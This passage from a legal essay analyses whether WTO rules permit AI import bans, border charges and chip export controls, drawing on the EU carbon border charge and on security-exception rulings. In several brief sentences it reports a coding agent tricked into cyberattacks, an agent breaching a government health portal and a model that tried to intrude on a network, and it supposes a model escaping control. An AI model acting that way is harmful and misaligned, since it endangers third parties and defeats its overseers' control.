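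The emissions comparison works well enough for the most dangerous frontier models. The Appellate Body did not require every turtle population to visit American waters, so a panel should not require every foreign model to cause an accident in the importing country. A credible risk of a pandemic or of attacks on foreign hospitals should be enough of a connection. Hiring software that never leaves Country C would lack that connection.

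A sufficient nexus would not prove that the restriction works. European purchases of palm oil can encourage farmers to clear more land, so reducing demand has a fairly direct effect on emissions. Refusing to import a finished model has a weaker effect on how its developer behaves, and a small country could have a strong claim to be at risk but almost no influence over the developer.

The palm oil panels' point about demand supports the producer-based rule more than the country-based ban. Deciding which products residents may buy is an ordinary way to regulate a market. The country-based ban is harder to describe as a choice about domestic consumption, because it excludes even a model with an excellent safety case until the exporting country's parliament acts.

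### The coercion objection

Vidigal and Donoghue argue that the Appellate Body left too few limits on importing countries. If even-handed treatment is the only condition, a government with a large market can in effect regulate production in other countries. The panels' reasoning on climate change would let every WTO member impose its own rules in pursuit of a global aim. For AI, one government with a large market could require developers to keep detailed records of users' conversations while another required them to delete the same records.

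Developing countries have made similar complaints about the EU's deforestation regulation, which keeps products linked to forest clearance out of the European market. The regulation classifies countries as low, standard or high risk, and the required checks depend on the category. Seventeen developing countries signed a letter calling this system "inherently discriminatory and punitive", and Indonesian negotiators called the regulation "regulatory imperialism". The mixed system for AI would provoke the same objection, because developers in unlisted countries could still sell but would face more paperwork.

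One possible reply is that coercion has a narrow meaning in international law. The United States ended aid to Nicaragua, cut its sugar quota by 90 per cent and imposed a general trade embargo. In 1986, the International Court of Justice held that these steps did not breach the customary rule against intervening in another state's affairs, although the embargo violated a treaty between the two countries. Refusing one class of AI products is much milder than a general embargo.

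The shrimp rulings also take coercion into account, though indirectly. The Appellate Body called the "intended and actual coercive effect" on foreign governments perhaps the most conspicuous flaw in how the United States applied Section 609. The United States remedied this by requiring comparable results instead of an identical programme. Malaysia argued that this still violated its right to choose its own conservation policy, but it lost.

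Vidigal and Donoghue doubt that a general ban on coercion would work. They think a country surely could not make all its trade with a partner depend on the partner adopting a policy it happens to favour. But if a product, or the way it was made, is connected to the harm, they accept that calling a restriction coercive "seems to miss the point". By that standard, the coercion objection is weak against a rule on dangerous models but strong against a ban on ordinary chips from a country without an AI law.

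Their other concern is that a country may lower its own tariffs under a trade agreement in return for access to a market, then lose that access because of a new regulation. The 2024 text of the agreement between the EU and Mercosur deals with this through a "rebalancing mechanism", which lets a party bring a dispute over a measure that is lawful under the agreement but nullifies or substantially impairs the benefits that party was promised. Under such a clause, the EU could keep a lawful restriction on AI products but might have to compensate Brazil for lost sales.

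Vidigal and Donoghue acknowledge that it seems odd to make a government provide compensation for a lawful measure with a legitimate aim. But the GATT has long allowed "non-violation" complaints, in which a member seeks compensation for another member's lawful measure that it could not reasonably have expected. Such complaints rarely succeed.

For AI, a rebalancing clause would mainly protect countries that already export a lot. If Taiwan had such a clause with the importing country, it could calculate what its chip makers had lost. But a country whose first frontier developer had just started looking for foreign customers would have few past sales from which to calculate its losses, even if the restriction had closed its most promising market.

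## Would a charge at the border fare better than a ban?

A border charge on AI products would probably fare no better than a ban. The GATT's prohibition on import restrictions does not cover charges, but a charge on goods has to stay within the importing country's tariff commitments. A charge is also harder to defend as a safety measure than a ban. The closest existing model, which Russia has challenged at the WTO, is the EU's charge on the carbon emitted in making imported goods. The EU has a stronger legal position than a country charging for AI would have, because European producers pay a carbon price that an import charge can match.

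### How the EU's carbon charge works

European steel mills and cement works need a permit for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. They buy some permits at auction and get others free. Because permits cost money, production may move to countries with looser climate rules, which is called carbon leakage. Likewise, a state with strict AI safety rules worries that developers may move to countries with looser ones.

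The Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) puts a similar cost on imports. De Stefano (2026), in *The International Law Reading of the EU Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)*, lists the products it covers: cement, iron and steel, aluminium, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. Importers must buy certificates for goods that have entered since January 2026, although sales of certificates start only on 1 February 2027. One certificate covers one tonne of carbon dioxide, and its price follows the EU's permit auctions. The number due is:

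Certificates = embedded emissions − allowance for free EU permits − (carbon price paid abroad ÷ certificate price)

Embedded emissions are those released in making the product. The allowance for free permits keeps importers from paying for emissions that a European factory may still release without charge, and it shrinks as the EU phases out those permits.

Suppose an importer buys a tonne of hot-rolled steel coil from India without verified data from the mill, so it has to use the EU's default emissions figure. Smith, in *European Commission provides critical CBAM cost component*, puts the charge at €254.13 for early 2026, which is 3.372 certificates at €75.36 each. By the third quarter a certificate cost €82.32, according to Crane (2026), in *SKDM’de üçüncü çeyrek fiyatı 82,32 euro*, so the charge would be about €278. If Indian carbon pricing had cost the mill €20 for that tonne (an invented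 figure), the charge would fall to about €258. Verified data could reduce it much more. Smith reports an estimate that using the mill's actual emissions could cut the charge to about a fifth.

The European Commission published rules for deducting carbon costs paid abroad in November 2026. Haas (2026) explains in *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM* that importers may deduct carbon taxes and payments under compulsory trading schemes, including those of China, India, South Korea, Türkiye and the United Kingdom. Only money the producer actually paid counts, so free permits and refunds reduce the deduction. An importer that uses default emissions values must also use the Commission's default figure for the foreign carbon price.

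The EU's carbon border charge exempts goods from Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland, because those countries belong to the EU's permit market or have linked their own market to it.

### Russia's complaint

Russia requested consultations, the first step in a WTO dispute, on 12 May 2025. The EU refused on 26 May because of Russia's war against Ukraine. Interfax's *Russia request WTO panel to adjudicate carbon border adjustment mechanism dispute* (2026) dates the refusal to May 2026. However, the Climate Litigation Database's *European Union and its Member States — Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism* lists the EU's reply under 2025, and *EU rejects talks with Russia on carbon tax, backs Ukraine* (Velhan, 2025) quoted the reply at the time.

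Russia then asked for a panel. The EU blocked the request on 24 July 2026, which WTO rules allow a defending member to do once. Russia asked again on 25 September, and the members set up the panel for the dispute, DS639. According to EUROMETAL's *WTO establishes CBAM dispute panel at Russia’s request* (2026), the EU will take part but deal only with the panel, not with Russia. bangkokbiznews' *‘รัสเซีย’เปิดศึกกติกาคาร์บอน‘ยุโรป ’ WTOสั่งสอบ‘CBAM–ระบบ ETS’* (2026) names 18 members that reserved the right to join as third parties, including the United States, China, India and Brazil, as well as Norway and Switzerland, whose goods are exempt. The panel had not ruled by early December 2026.

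Russia claims that CBAM breaches most-favoured-nation treatment, national treatment, the tariff ceilings, the prohibition on import restrictions, and the rules on transparency and import licensing. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *Russia Brings WTO Claims Against CBAM and Other Countries Express Serious Concerns*, Russia argues more specifically in its 2025 request that the EU gives too little credit for other countries' climate policies, and that the EU's default values and calculation methods ignore those countries' own systems for measuring emissions.

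Russia separately claims that the EU's free permits are a prohibited export subsidy. The EU gives more of them to sectors at risk of carbon leakage, which it identifies partly by how much they trade. Garg (2026), in *The EU CBAM is taken to the WTO*, explains that Russia makes this claim because exports count towards that measure.

The EU has said little in public about the merits. *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026* (2026), published by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, calls CBAM a climate policy tool designed in a "non-discriminatory and even-handed manner". It also states that the EU has suspended its WTO obligations towards Russia to protect its essential security interests. If the panel decided the case on security grounds, it might never rule on whether CBAM is lawful for steel from India or Brazil.

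Those countries have their own objections. Squire Patton Boggs reports that Brazil and China consider CBAM contrary to the principle in climate treaties that richer countries should carry more of the burden. India calls it arbitrary and a disguised restriction on trade, and Indonesia considers it discriminatory. Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Türkiye and Paraguay have also expressed doubts. None of these countries had started a dispute when Russia did. According to Interfax's *Russia's WTO case against EU over carbon border mechanism* (2025), Russia's economy ministry said it also wanted to discourage similar measures elsewhere.

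### What could decide the case

De Stefano thinks CBAM's exemption for four countries breaches most-favoured-nation treatment, because Swiss and Indian cement are like products even if making one of them released more carbon. But he expects the EU to be able to justify CBAM under the general exceptions for life and health and for natural resources, provided it also satisfies the chapeau. His main criticism, based on climate law, is that CBAM gives no special treatment to the poorest countries.

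The EU has a good reason to exempt Swiss goods from its carbon border charge, because Swiss producers already pay a carbon price in a linked market. A country that exempted AI products from places whose rules it judged adequate would be relying on its own opinion of foreign laws, and could not point to a price that the developers had paid.

Default values are a more serious weakness. In *US – Gasoline* (1996), American rules for cleaner petrol let domestic refiners measure their progress against the quality of their own petrol in 1990, but foreign refiners generally had to use a fixed standard. The United States said it could not easily check foreign records. The Appellate Body found that the United States had not done enough to seek help from the governments of Venezuela and Brazil, which had brought the case, and the US defence failed under the chapeau.

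CBAM is milder because a foreign mill can use its own verified data. How much milder depends largely on whether small producers can realistically get their data verified and how far the default values exceed normal emissions. An AI charge would need default values too. If a foreign developer did not open its accounts, the importing country would have to guess how much the developer had spent on safety, and there is no established profession of auditors to check that guess.

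Credit for other policies could matter just as much. Suppose a country orders its steel mills to install cleaner furnaces but puts no price on carbon. Importers get no deduction for the cost of the furnaces. The EU can reply that a cleaner furnace lowers embedded emissions, so the importer needs fewer certificates. That reply works for importers with verified data but not for those using default values. The shrimp rulings, which required the United States to accept foreign programmes with comparable results, give Russia some support here.

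This problem would be worse for AI because nearly all AI safety laws set rules rather than prices. To be fair, an importing country would have to put a monetary value on another country's licensing system, inspections and liability law. Otherwise, the other country could object, as Denmark did to the Belgian family levy, that a different system can cost producers just as much.

### Equivalent to which tax?

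Besides setting the tariff ceilings, GATT Article II forbids a member to add other import charges unless it recorded them in its schedule.

Article II:2(a) exempts a charge equivalent to an internal tax on the like domestic product, or on an article used to make the imported product. Trade lawyers call this border tax adjustment. If a country taxes domestic whisky at €5 a bottle, it may collect €5 at the border on each imported bottle. In a 2008 dispute over Indian duties on alcohol, the Appellate Body held that "equivalent" requires comparing both the nature and the amount of the two charges.

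The most useful precedent for environmental charges is *US – Superfund* (1987). The United States taxed certain chemicals to pay for cleaning up toxic waste. It also taxed imported substances made from those chemicals, charging the tax that would have been due on the chemicals if the maker had bought them in the United States. The European Economic Community objected that making the imports had caused no pollution in the United States. The GATT panel allowed the tax on the imported substances because the rules on border adjustment do not depend on a tax's purpose.

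The panel was less comfortable with a penalty rate. Importers who did not report which chemicals they had used could owe 5 per cent of the product's value, a sum unrelated to the chemicals. The panel thought this charge would breach national treatment, but it found that the law itself did not, because American officials had the power to avoid imposing the charge. A default value for carbon or for safety spending is open to the same objection if officials set it high to punish missing data.

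Whether CBAM qualifies for the exception is uncertain. A permit bought at auction resembles a tax, but the EU's Court of Justice held in a 2011 case about airlines that the permit scheme was not a tax or charge on fuel. It is also hard to describe carbon dioxide emitted during steelmaking as an article from which the steel was made. If CBAM does not qualify, the EU will probably need to rely on the general exceptions.

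A more basic problem with an AI charge is that there is no domestic tax for it to match. A domestic developer preparing a safety case pays engineers, testers and lawyers, and the government receives nothing except perhaps a filing fee. In 1970, a GATT working party agreed that governments could not adjust at the border for payroll taxes and social security charges, because these do not fall directly on products. Safety engineers' salaries are even less like a tax on a product, because they are not taxes at all.

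The importing country could call its charge an ordinary customs duty, but the ceilings on those duties would let it add little. Suppose a household robot costs $2,000, the country has promised a maximum duty of 3 per cent, and it already charges 1 per cent. It could add at most $40. It would also have to charge the same duty on robots from every WTO member except any trade-agreement partners, even if the robots came from a country with excellent AI laws. It could add no duty on the many chips for which members have promised a zero rate.

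A legislature might try to create the missing tax by imposing one on every robot without a safety case, foreign or domestic, but only importers would pay it, because the example law forbids domestic developers to sell such robots at all. If robots with and without safety cases are like products, the tax would breach national treatment. The legislature could fix this by letting domestic developers pay the tax and sell without a safety case too, but that would give up its safety requirement at home.

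The importing country could collect one charge quite safely. Article II:2(c) permits fees that match the cost of services rendered, so a regulator that spends $300,000 examining a foreign safety case may bill the developer for it, as long as it treats domestic applicants the same way. Such a fee belongs with the producer-based rule, since it pays for an inspection rather than trying to recover what the developer saved by avoiding one.

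### How much is an avoided safety case worth?

Even if the law allowed an AI charge in principle, officials would still have to calculate it. A charge per tonne makes sense for steel because a mill that doubles its output emits roughly twice as much carbon. A charge per sale would be harder to justify for AI, since a developer can double its sales without needing a second safety case.

Take a developer in Country C that avoids a $20 million safety case. It sells 400,000 robots worldwide, 50,000 of them in the importing country, at $2,000 each. These invented numbers produce very different charges:

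| How officials calculate the charge | Charge per robot | Total collected |
|---|---:|---:|
| Spread the cost over worldwide sales | $50 | $2.5 million |
| Recover the whole cost from sales in the importing country | $400 | $20 million |
| The same, but sales there fall to 10,000 | $2,000 | $20 million |
| Spread over worldwide sales, with credit for $18 million of voluntary safety work | $5 | $250,000 |

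If five countries used the second method, the developer would pay $100 million for having saved $20 million, even though the method looks fair to a domestic rival that sells only at home and has to recover its own $20 million there. In the third row, oddly, the charge on each robot rises as the developer sells fewer, until it equals the price of the robot.

The first method is the easiest to defend, but it depends on worldwide sales figures that only the developer has. Officials would also have to choose the starting figure, which is the cost the developer avoided. A safety case that costs $20 million in the importing country might cost $8 million in Country C, where engineers earn less. If the developer replaced its model after six months, officials would have to decide whether it had avoided one safety case or two.

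The fourth row shows that without credit for its own safety work, a careful developer in a country with weak rules pays $50 a robot instead of the $5 that reflects its real saving. To give that credit, officials have to inspect the work, so the charge is no longer simple to administer and loses a possible advantage.

### Paying to sell an unsafe product

A charge restricts trade less than a ban, which helps when a panel weighs whether a measure is necessary. But it is difficult to show that a charge contributes to safety, because paying $50 to import a robot that might injure its owner does not make the robot less dangerous.

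Carbon is different because the harm comes from total emissions. If a carbon price leads some mills to emit less, the climate benefits even if other mills pay it and keep emitting. Making one robot safer does not offset the harm from another that attacks its owner. If a model might help someone start an epidemic, a single sale to the wrong customer could be enough to cause one.

With the numbers above, the charge would not encourage the developer to prepare a safety case, though the importing country could argue that it does. At $50 a robot, the developer owes $2.5 million in that country and would have to spend $20 million on a safety case to avoid the charge. The two sums are equal only if every country where it sells robots imposes the same charge. Officials could make a safety case worthwhile by raising the charge to $400 or more a robot, but the charge would then exceed the developer's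 avoided cost on those sales and look like a penalty.

The charge has the least effect on the developers that matter most, those whose models a regulator would have refused to approve. Such a developer has avoided losing its whole product as well as paying for a safety case, so a charge based on the price of the safety case would be small by comparison.

Revenue from the charge could pay for monitoring or research on defences, which would give the charge some connection to safety. An exporting country would answer that the importing country could pay for these from general taxation, without burdening foreign products in particular.

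Adding a safety requirement does not justify the charge either. If every foreign developer has to file a safety case before selling, none has avoided that cost, so the charge should be zero. Any higher charge would have to offset other differences, such as lower wages or cheaper electricity abroad, and the general exceptions do not cover charges that equalise those costs.

### Charging for a remote service

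A chatbot's answers do not pass through customs, so the importing country would need another way to collect the charge. It could make foreign providers register and pay, as many countries already do for value added tax on digital services, or make business customers withhold part of each payment, as Argentina did with interest paid to foreign lenders. Withholding would work for large business contracts, such as a bank's, but would hardly be practical for individuals with monthly subscriptions.

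Suppose a developer with the same $20 million saving earns $200 million a year from its chatbot, $10 million of it in the importing country. That country's share of the saving is 5 per cent, or $1 million, so it would charge 10 per cent of local revenue. If the chatbot is free, there is no revenue to charge. Officials could charge for each user instead, but they would have to rely on the developer's count, and some users hide their location.

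CBAM already covers electricity, which never passes through a port in a container. Grid operators meter it, and emissions rise with the amount generated. Providers also meter AI use in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. But the safety costs a developer avoids do not rise with each token, and usually only the developer counts the tokens.

Resellers make the charge harder to collect. If a company in Country B buys access to a model from Country C and resells it as part of an accounting program, the importing country has to decide whether to charge for the program, the model or neither. A charge on the data transfer would also raise the question of customs duties on electronic transmissions.

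A charge on services faces fewer legal limits than one on goods. The GATS has no tariff ceilings, so the importing country doesn't need an equivalent domestic tax. A charge is not normally a quota, so it should comply with the market-access duty unless it works as a cap on supply.

The non-discrimination duties still apply to a charge. If the charge depends on the provider's home country, it breaches most-favoured-nation treatment if the services are alike, which the Appellate Body left undecided in Argentina's case. In a listed sector, it would probably breach national treatment too, because the Appellate Body has rejected levelling the playing field as a reason for treating like foreign services worse.

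The one GATS exception written for taxes, Article XIV(d), excuses a breach of national treatment if the difference in treatment is meant to impose or collect direct taxes fairly or effectively. Direct taxes are taxes on income or capital, so a charge on sales or users would not qualify. The importing country would have to rely on the exceptions for life, morals or public order, where it would face the same objection that payment does not make a model safer.

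A country that never listed computer services could avoid most of these problems by charging all foreign AI providers the same rate. But the charge could then no longer depend on foreign safety rules, because providers from countries with strict AI laws would have to pay the same rate as everyone else.

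## Can the security exceptions carry an AI restriction?

The security exceptions could probably excuse an AI restriction against a hostile state during a grave crisis, or one that keeps chips from a foreign army, but probably not an ordinary import ban based on other countries' AI safety rules. This assumes that a tribunal may review a security claim, as every WTO panel to consider the question has held. The United States maintains that each member judges its own security. If the United States is right, any version of the example law would be safe from challenge under the GATT and the GATS once the importing country invoked the security exceptions.

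The security exceptions appeal to governments because they have no chapeau. A member that qualifies may discriminate openly, and it doesn't have to prove that a milder measure would have failed.

### The listed circumstances

GATT Article XXI(b) lets a member take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in three circumstances:

1. The action relates to fissionable materials, such as enriched uranium, or to the materials they come from.
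2. It relates to trade in arms, or to trade in other goods "directly or indirectly for the purpose of supplying a military establishment".
3. The member takes it "in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

*International Trade Law Through the Cases* (Weiler, Arato and colleagues, 2025) reprints GATT Article XXI beside its GATS counterpart, Article XIV *bis*. The two are nearly identical, but the military clause in the GATS covers only services that provision a military establishment. The GATS also requires members to inform the Council for Trade in Services when they take security measures and when they end them. Both agreements separately allow members to act under their United Nations Charter obligations to maintain peace, so a binding Security Council resolution on AI could justify restrictions that the three circumstances in Article XXI(b) do not cover.

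The TBT Agreement has no exception for trade restrictions comparable to GATT Article XXI. Instead, it lists national security as a legitimate objective for technical regulations. Article XXI refers to obligations in "this Agreement", meaning the GATT, so it is doubtful whether it could excuse a robot safety rule that breached the TBT Agreement.

### Who decides whether there is an emergency?

The United States argues that the words "which it considers" govern the whole provision, including the list. In the dispute over Hong Kong labels, USTR's *U.S. Oral Opening Statement* (2021) called essential security an "inherently political and subjective judgment" reserved for each member. If so, a panel could only note that a member had invoked the exception.

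The opposing view is that these words give a member discretion over what is necessary, but not over whether a listed circumstance exists. The first panel to rule on the question took this view in *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (DS512, 2019). As its relations with Ukraine collapsed from 2014 on, Russia stopped much Ukrainian freight from crossing its territory to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia argued that the panel had no jurisdiction, and offered little explanation beyond a "hypothetical question" about unrest in a neighbouring country.

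The panel's approach can be set out as five questions:

1. Does a listed circumstance exist as a matter of fact?
2. For an emergency, did the member act while it was going on?
3. Has the member identified its essential security interests in good faith? The further the situation is from armed conflict, the more precisely it must do so.
4. Could the measure plausibly protect those interests?
5. If so, is the measure necessary? The member decides this for itself.

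The panel described an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Political or economic differences are not enough unless they also raise defence, military or public-order interests. Russia won because the UN General Assembly had recognised the situation as involving armed conflict and the transit bans were plausibly connected to it.

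The drafting history supports this reading. In 1947, the American delegate said that an exception for any measure relating to security "would permit anything under the sun". For an emergency, he gave the example of the period before the United States entered the Second World War, when it already controlled its imports and exports because of the fighting in Europe.

When members adopted the ruling, the United States objected that the panel had dismissed the self-judging interpretation in two sentences and had made Russia's case on Russia's behalf. The second objection is partly fair, since Russia had barely explained itself. But the panel's reading is better, because the list of circumstances would limit very little if a member could decide for itself whether one of them existed. The EU welcomed the ruling, although it has since invoked its own essential security interests against Russia in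 the carbon charge dispute.

*Saudi Arabia – IPRs* (DS567, 2020) applied the same test to an identical clause in the WTO's agreement on intellectual property. Saudi Arabia had cut all ties with Qatar in 2017, accusing it of supporting terrorism. Qatar complained that Saudi Arabia was letting a broadcaster called beoutQ pirate the programmes of beIN, a Qatari company. The panel accepted that there was an emergency. It excused measures that kept beIN from hiring Saudi lawyers, because they followed from the decision to end contact with Qatar. But it found no plausible connection between Saudi security and the failure to prosecute beoutQ. Similarly, if an AI law's ban on foreign chatbots served a security purpose but its subsidies or exemptions did not, a panel could excuse only the ban.

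### The stricter rulings of 2022

In December 2022, panels ruled against the United States in two sets of disputes. The first concerned duties of 25 per cent on steel and 10 per cent on aluminium, which Washington defended by citing worldwide overcapacity. The WTO panel (2022) in China's case did not find that the United States had imposed the duties in time of war or another emergency. Kobayashi's Japanese-language case study, *米国－通商拡大法 232条鉄鋼・アルミ措置*, explains that the panel required a situation at least comparable to war in gravity. The United States also breached most-favoured-nation treatment by exempting metal from countries such as Australia and South Korea.

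The second ruling concerned a US requirement that goods made in Hong Kong carry the label "China", introduced after China imposed a national security law on Hong Kong in 2020. The WTO panel noted that an emergency must occur in relations between states or other participants in international relations, and it required a near-breakdown in those relations. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *U.S. Again Rejects WTO Ruling on National Security Grounds* quotes the panel's conclusion that the situation had not reached "a threshold of requisite gravity".

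Kim (2025) reads the panel rulings as limiting the exception to responses to war or a complete severance of relations, and concludes that the CHIPS Act, which subsidises American chip factories, would not qualify. "Complete" may be slightly too strong, because the labels panel would have accepted a near-breakdown in relations. *The Russia – Traffic in Transit Panel Report* (International Economic Law and Policy Blog, 2019) suggested that the United States might already be in a state of "heightened tension or crisis". The post acknowledged that this might be a minority view, and the 2022 panels made it harder to defend.

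USTR (2022) rejected the panels' steel rulings, saying that the WTO had no authority to second-guess a member's security decisions. The United States appealed the rulings, so WTO members never adopted them. It also planned to seek an authoritative interpretation of Article XXI from the members, according to *United States Notifies Intent to Appeal WTO Panel Reports on Section 232*. *Russia – Traffic in Transit* remains the only adopted ruling on the clause, which the Appellate Body has never interpreted.

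### Is a dangerous foreign model an emergency?

Suppose a developer in Country C sells a chatbot that can find flaws in the software that controls power grids. C has no AI safety law. The importing country fears that criminals will use the chatbot, so it bars every AI product from C. If a panel can review the decision, the importing country will have trouble proving an emergency.

Crime is usually a matter for the police, even if it crosses a border, but an attack with a government behind it is different. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes an espionage campaign, disclosed by Anthropic in November 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group tricked the company's coding agent into attacking roughly thirty organisations. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. A more destructive operation, such as one that shut down a country's hospitals,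 could bring two governments close to breaking off relations.

Even then, the importing country would have to explain how its ban helped. The group in that campaign used an American model, so a ban on Chinese models would not have stopped it. The importing country would have a better argument if C's government could use the product itself to collect information, for example through the cameras on household robots.

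Loss of control fits the clause even less well. A model that escapes its developer may be very dangerous even if no government has done anything hostile. When an OpenAI agent breached the Australian Medicare portal, relations between Australia and the United States did not come close to breaking down. If an escaped model were attacking foreign power stations and its home government refused to help stop it, the resulting conflict between governments might qualify, but the importing country would then be relying on that conflict and not on the escape alone.

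Another difficulty is that the exception covers action taken during an emergency, while a safety law is meant to prevent a disaster. Latent conflict and heightened tension can count as an emergency, which leaves some room for prevention, as the American example from before 1941 suggests. But a permanent statute about what future models might do resembles that example much less than a temporary ban adopted while a neighbour's troops gather at the border.

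The country-based ban is also too broad, because a crisis with Country C would do little to explain why products from Kenya or Peru are excluded. The labels panel noted that an emergency does not have to be exclusively between the importing and exporting countries. An importing country might therefore bar a third country's products if C was routing its own products through that country. But the importing country would need some reason to believe this was happening, and the third country's lack of an AI statute does not provide a reason.

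The border charge would let the supposed threat in once the importer paid, which makes a security purpose hard to believe. The producer-based rule could plausibly protect security by keeping out a model that helps attackers, but it would still have to fit one of the circumstances listed in the security exceptions. It already has a better defence under the general exceptions.

Under the American view, a panel would have to accept the importing country's declaration of an emergency, so none of this would matter. Country C could then declare an emergency too and exclude the importing country's AI products, even if its real aim was to protect a local developer.

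### When does AI supply an army?

The military-supply clause is more promising for chips because it does not require an emergency. No WTO panel has interpreted its limits, but the panel in *Russia – Traffic in Transit* observed that the words "relating to" require a close and genuine relationship between a measure and its aim.

A ban on importing C's chips restricts the wrong users, because it keeps the chips from buyers in the importing country while C's own army can still use them. The clause could cover a ban on chips meant for the importing country's armed forces, but the country-based ban also blocks chips for games consoles and university laboratories.

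The importing country might argue that its army will need domestic chip factories in wartime, and that imports would put them out of business. Sweden made a similar argument in 1975 when it limited shoe imports, saying that a neutral country needed to be able to make its own. Other governments doubted it, and Sweden dropped most of the limits within two years. Chips matter more to a modern army than shoes do, but the clause refers to trade that supplies the military, and using it to protect a whole industry would require a very broad reading. In 1947, the American delegate warned against an exception so wide that governments could use it to maintain industries.

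An export control fits the wording much better, because it can stop chips before they reach a foreign army. Much depends on how far "indirectly" extends. The connection is easy to see when the buyer builds guidance systems for an army. But a reading broad enough to include sales to a civilian cloud company that might one day have a military customer could also cover lorries, fuel and wheat.

This difficulty is greater for general-purpose models, because the same subscription can help a military officer plan an attack and a teacher plan a lesson. Under the GATS clause, a government could restrict the officer's subscription as a service that provisions a military establishment, but it would need another exception to restrict the teacher's.

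### American measures in practice

The United States has restricted or considered restricting both AI imports and AI exports. None of the measures below depends on whether another country has adequate AI safety laws.

| Measure | What it restricts | What it mainly rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed bar on Chinese models | Imports | Rivalry and fear of dependence, with a cybersecurity argument |
| Order against DeepSeek | Government purchases and use | Data security |
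| Bar on new foreign humanoid robots | Imports | Apparently rivalry with China |
| 25 per cent chip tariff | Imports, mostly for resale abroad | Revenue and supply chains |
| Chip controls since October 2022 | Exports | Military and technological rivalry |
| Licence order on Anthropic's models | Foreign access | Safety, especially hacking ability |
| Remote-access rule | Exports of chips to data centres | Rivalry and evasion of earlier controls |

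#### Imports

In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a powerful model with downloadable weights. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, citing Axios, reports that US officials responded by reviving earlier ideas, including a trade blacklist, an official warning against Chinese models, and an order making American companies liable for security breaches involving Chinese models they hosted. The stated concern was cybersecurity. Critics, including David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, replied that leading American developers wanted the government to eliminate cheaper competitors.

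Woodward and Rogoyski report that, in a joint test by British and American government institutes, Kimi K3 broke all the way through a simulated company network once in ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The strongest American models succeeded six or seven times in ten, although the testers had switched off some of those models' safeguards. An American government could use the result to argue that Kimi K3 is dangerous, but it would find it hard to argue that the danger is specific to Chinese models. Downloadable weights present a distinct risk, but American companies publish them too.

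By late November, the push had produced much less than a ban. The Department of Homeland Security had ordered civilian agencies to remove the products of DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, from their systems. ABC News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (2026) reports that the order, issued in July but made public only in October, cites Chinese servers and the Chinese authorities' possible access to American data. The United States hardly needs the security exceptions for this order, because the main non-discrimination duties in the GATT and the GATS do not cover what governments buy for their own use.

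US officials were considering a rule that would require private companies to disclose their use of Chinese models. Under the plan described in AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a company such as Airbnb would have to post this on its website. Some officials wanted to discourage reliance on the models without provoking industry or Beijing. Airbnb says it uses only a few Chinese models and runs them only through American providers, which weakens the argument about Chinese servers. A Republican committee chairman replied that risks remain even when a model runs on American infrastructure.

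If such a rule made Chinese services less competitive than like services from elsewhere, it could breach most-favoured-nation treatment. The security defence would then resemble the one that failed in the dispute over labels on Hong Kong goods. A full ban would also breach the US commitment to open market access for computer services.

In either case, the United States would have to show an emergency in its relations with China. Yet President Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington in September 2026, and the two governments were discussing a system for notifying each other of AI incidents related to national security. The countries are serious rivals, but their relations do not appear to be near breakdown. The general exceptions would suit a cybersecurity rule better, provided that the rule also covered equally risky models from other countries.

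The restriction on humanoid robots is closer to the example law, because it stops a device at the border. ABC News reports that the Federal Communications Commission barred imports of new foreign-made models, which observers saw as aimed at China. A ban on foreign robots in general would conflict with GATT Article XI. To use the security exception, the United States would have to explain why a robot from an ally such as Japan also threatened it.

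The chip tariff has an even weaker connection to safety. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) explains that the 25 per cent duty, in force since 15 January, applies to a narrow range of advanced chips. It exempts chips for American data centres, research, start-ups and several other domestic uses. It therefore falls mainly on chips that pass through the United States on their way to foreign customers. In December 2025, President Trump had said that the United States would receive 25 per cent of Nvidia's H200 chip sales to China. The American constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain why the government taxes the chips when they enter the country.

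If the United States has committed to a zero duty on these chips, as it has on many others, the 25 per cent tariff breaches that commitment. The tariff also does little to keep chips out of military hands, because an army can use an H200 just as well once the importer has paid the duty. The government could argue that it was protecting the supply chain, but that is the kind of argument that failed for steel.

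#### Exports

In December 2022, China filed a WTO complaint against American export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking machines, which the United States had tightened two months earlier. The dispute, DS615, is still the main WTO complaint about AI hardware. Jaffe (2026), in *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, reports that China has expanded its complaint three times, most recently in January 2025, but that no panel has heard it. China argues that the controls breach most-favoured-nation treatment and the GATT's prohibition on export restrictions. It points out that American officials generally presume they will refuse licences for China but approve them for certain other countries.

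China also quotes an American statute on maintaining "leadership in science, technology, engineering and manufacturing". A panel could treat those words as evidence of commercial rivalry. The United States would answer that advanced chips help China's armed forces, and that a technological lead is itself a military asset. When Taiwan asked to join the consultations, USTR replied without conceding that the WTO could review the security question.

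Jaffe calls the case a "surprisingly close call". He finds that governments have avoided settling the legality of export controls since 1949, when Czechoslovakia complained about American export licences. GATT's members rejected that complaint by 17 votes to 1, without explaining how the security exception applied. The military-supply clause is the United States' best defence today, at least for chips likely to reach the Chinese army, but it is weaker for chips that a Chinese company wants for online shopping.

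Washington complicated that defence in January 2026. Mayer Brown reports that the Commerce Department stopped presuming it would refuse licences for H200-class chips and began reviewing applications case by case. Exporters must show that their customers can keep out unauthorised remote users, which fits a security purpose. But they must also show that sales to China will not delay American orders, a condition that protects American buyers.

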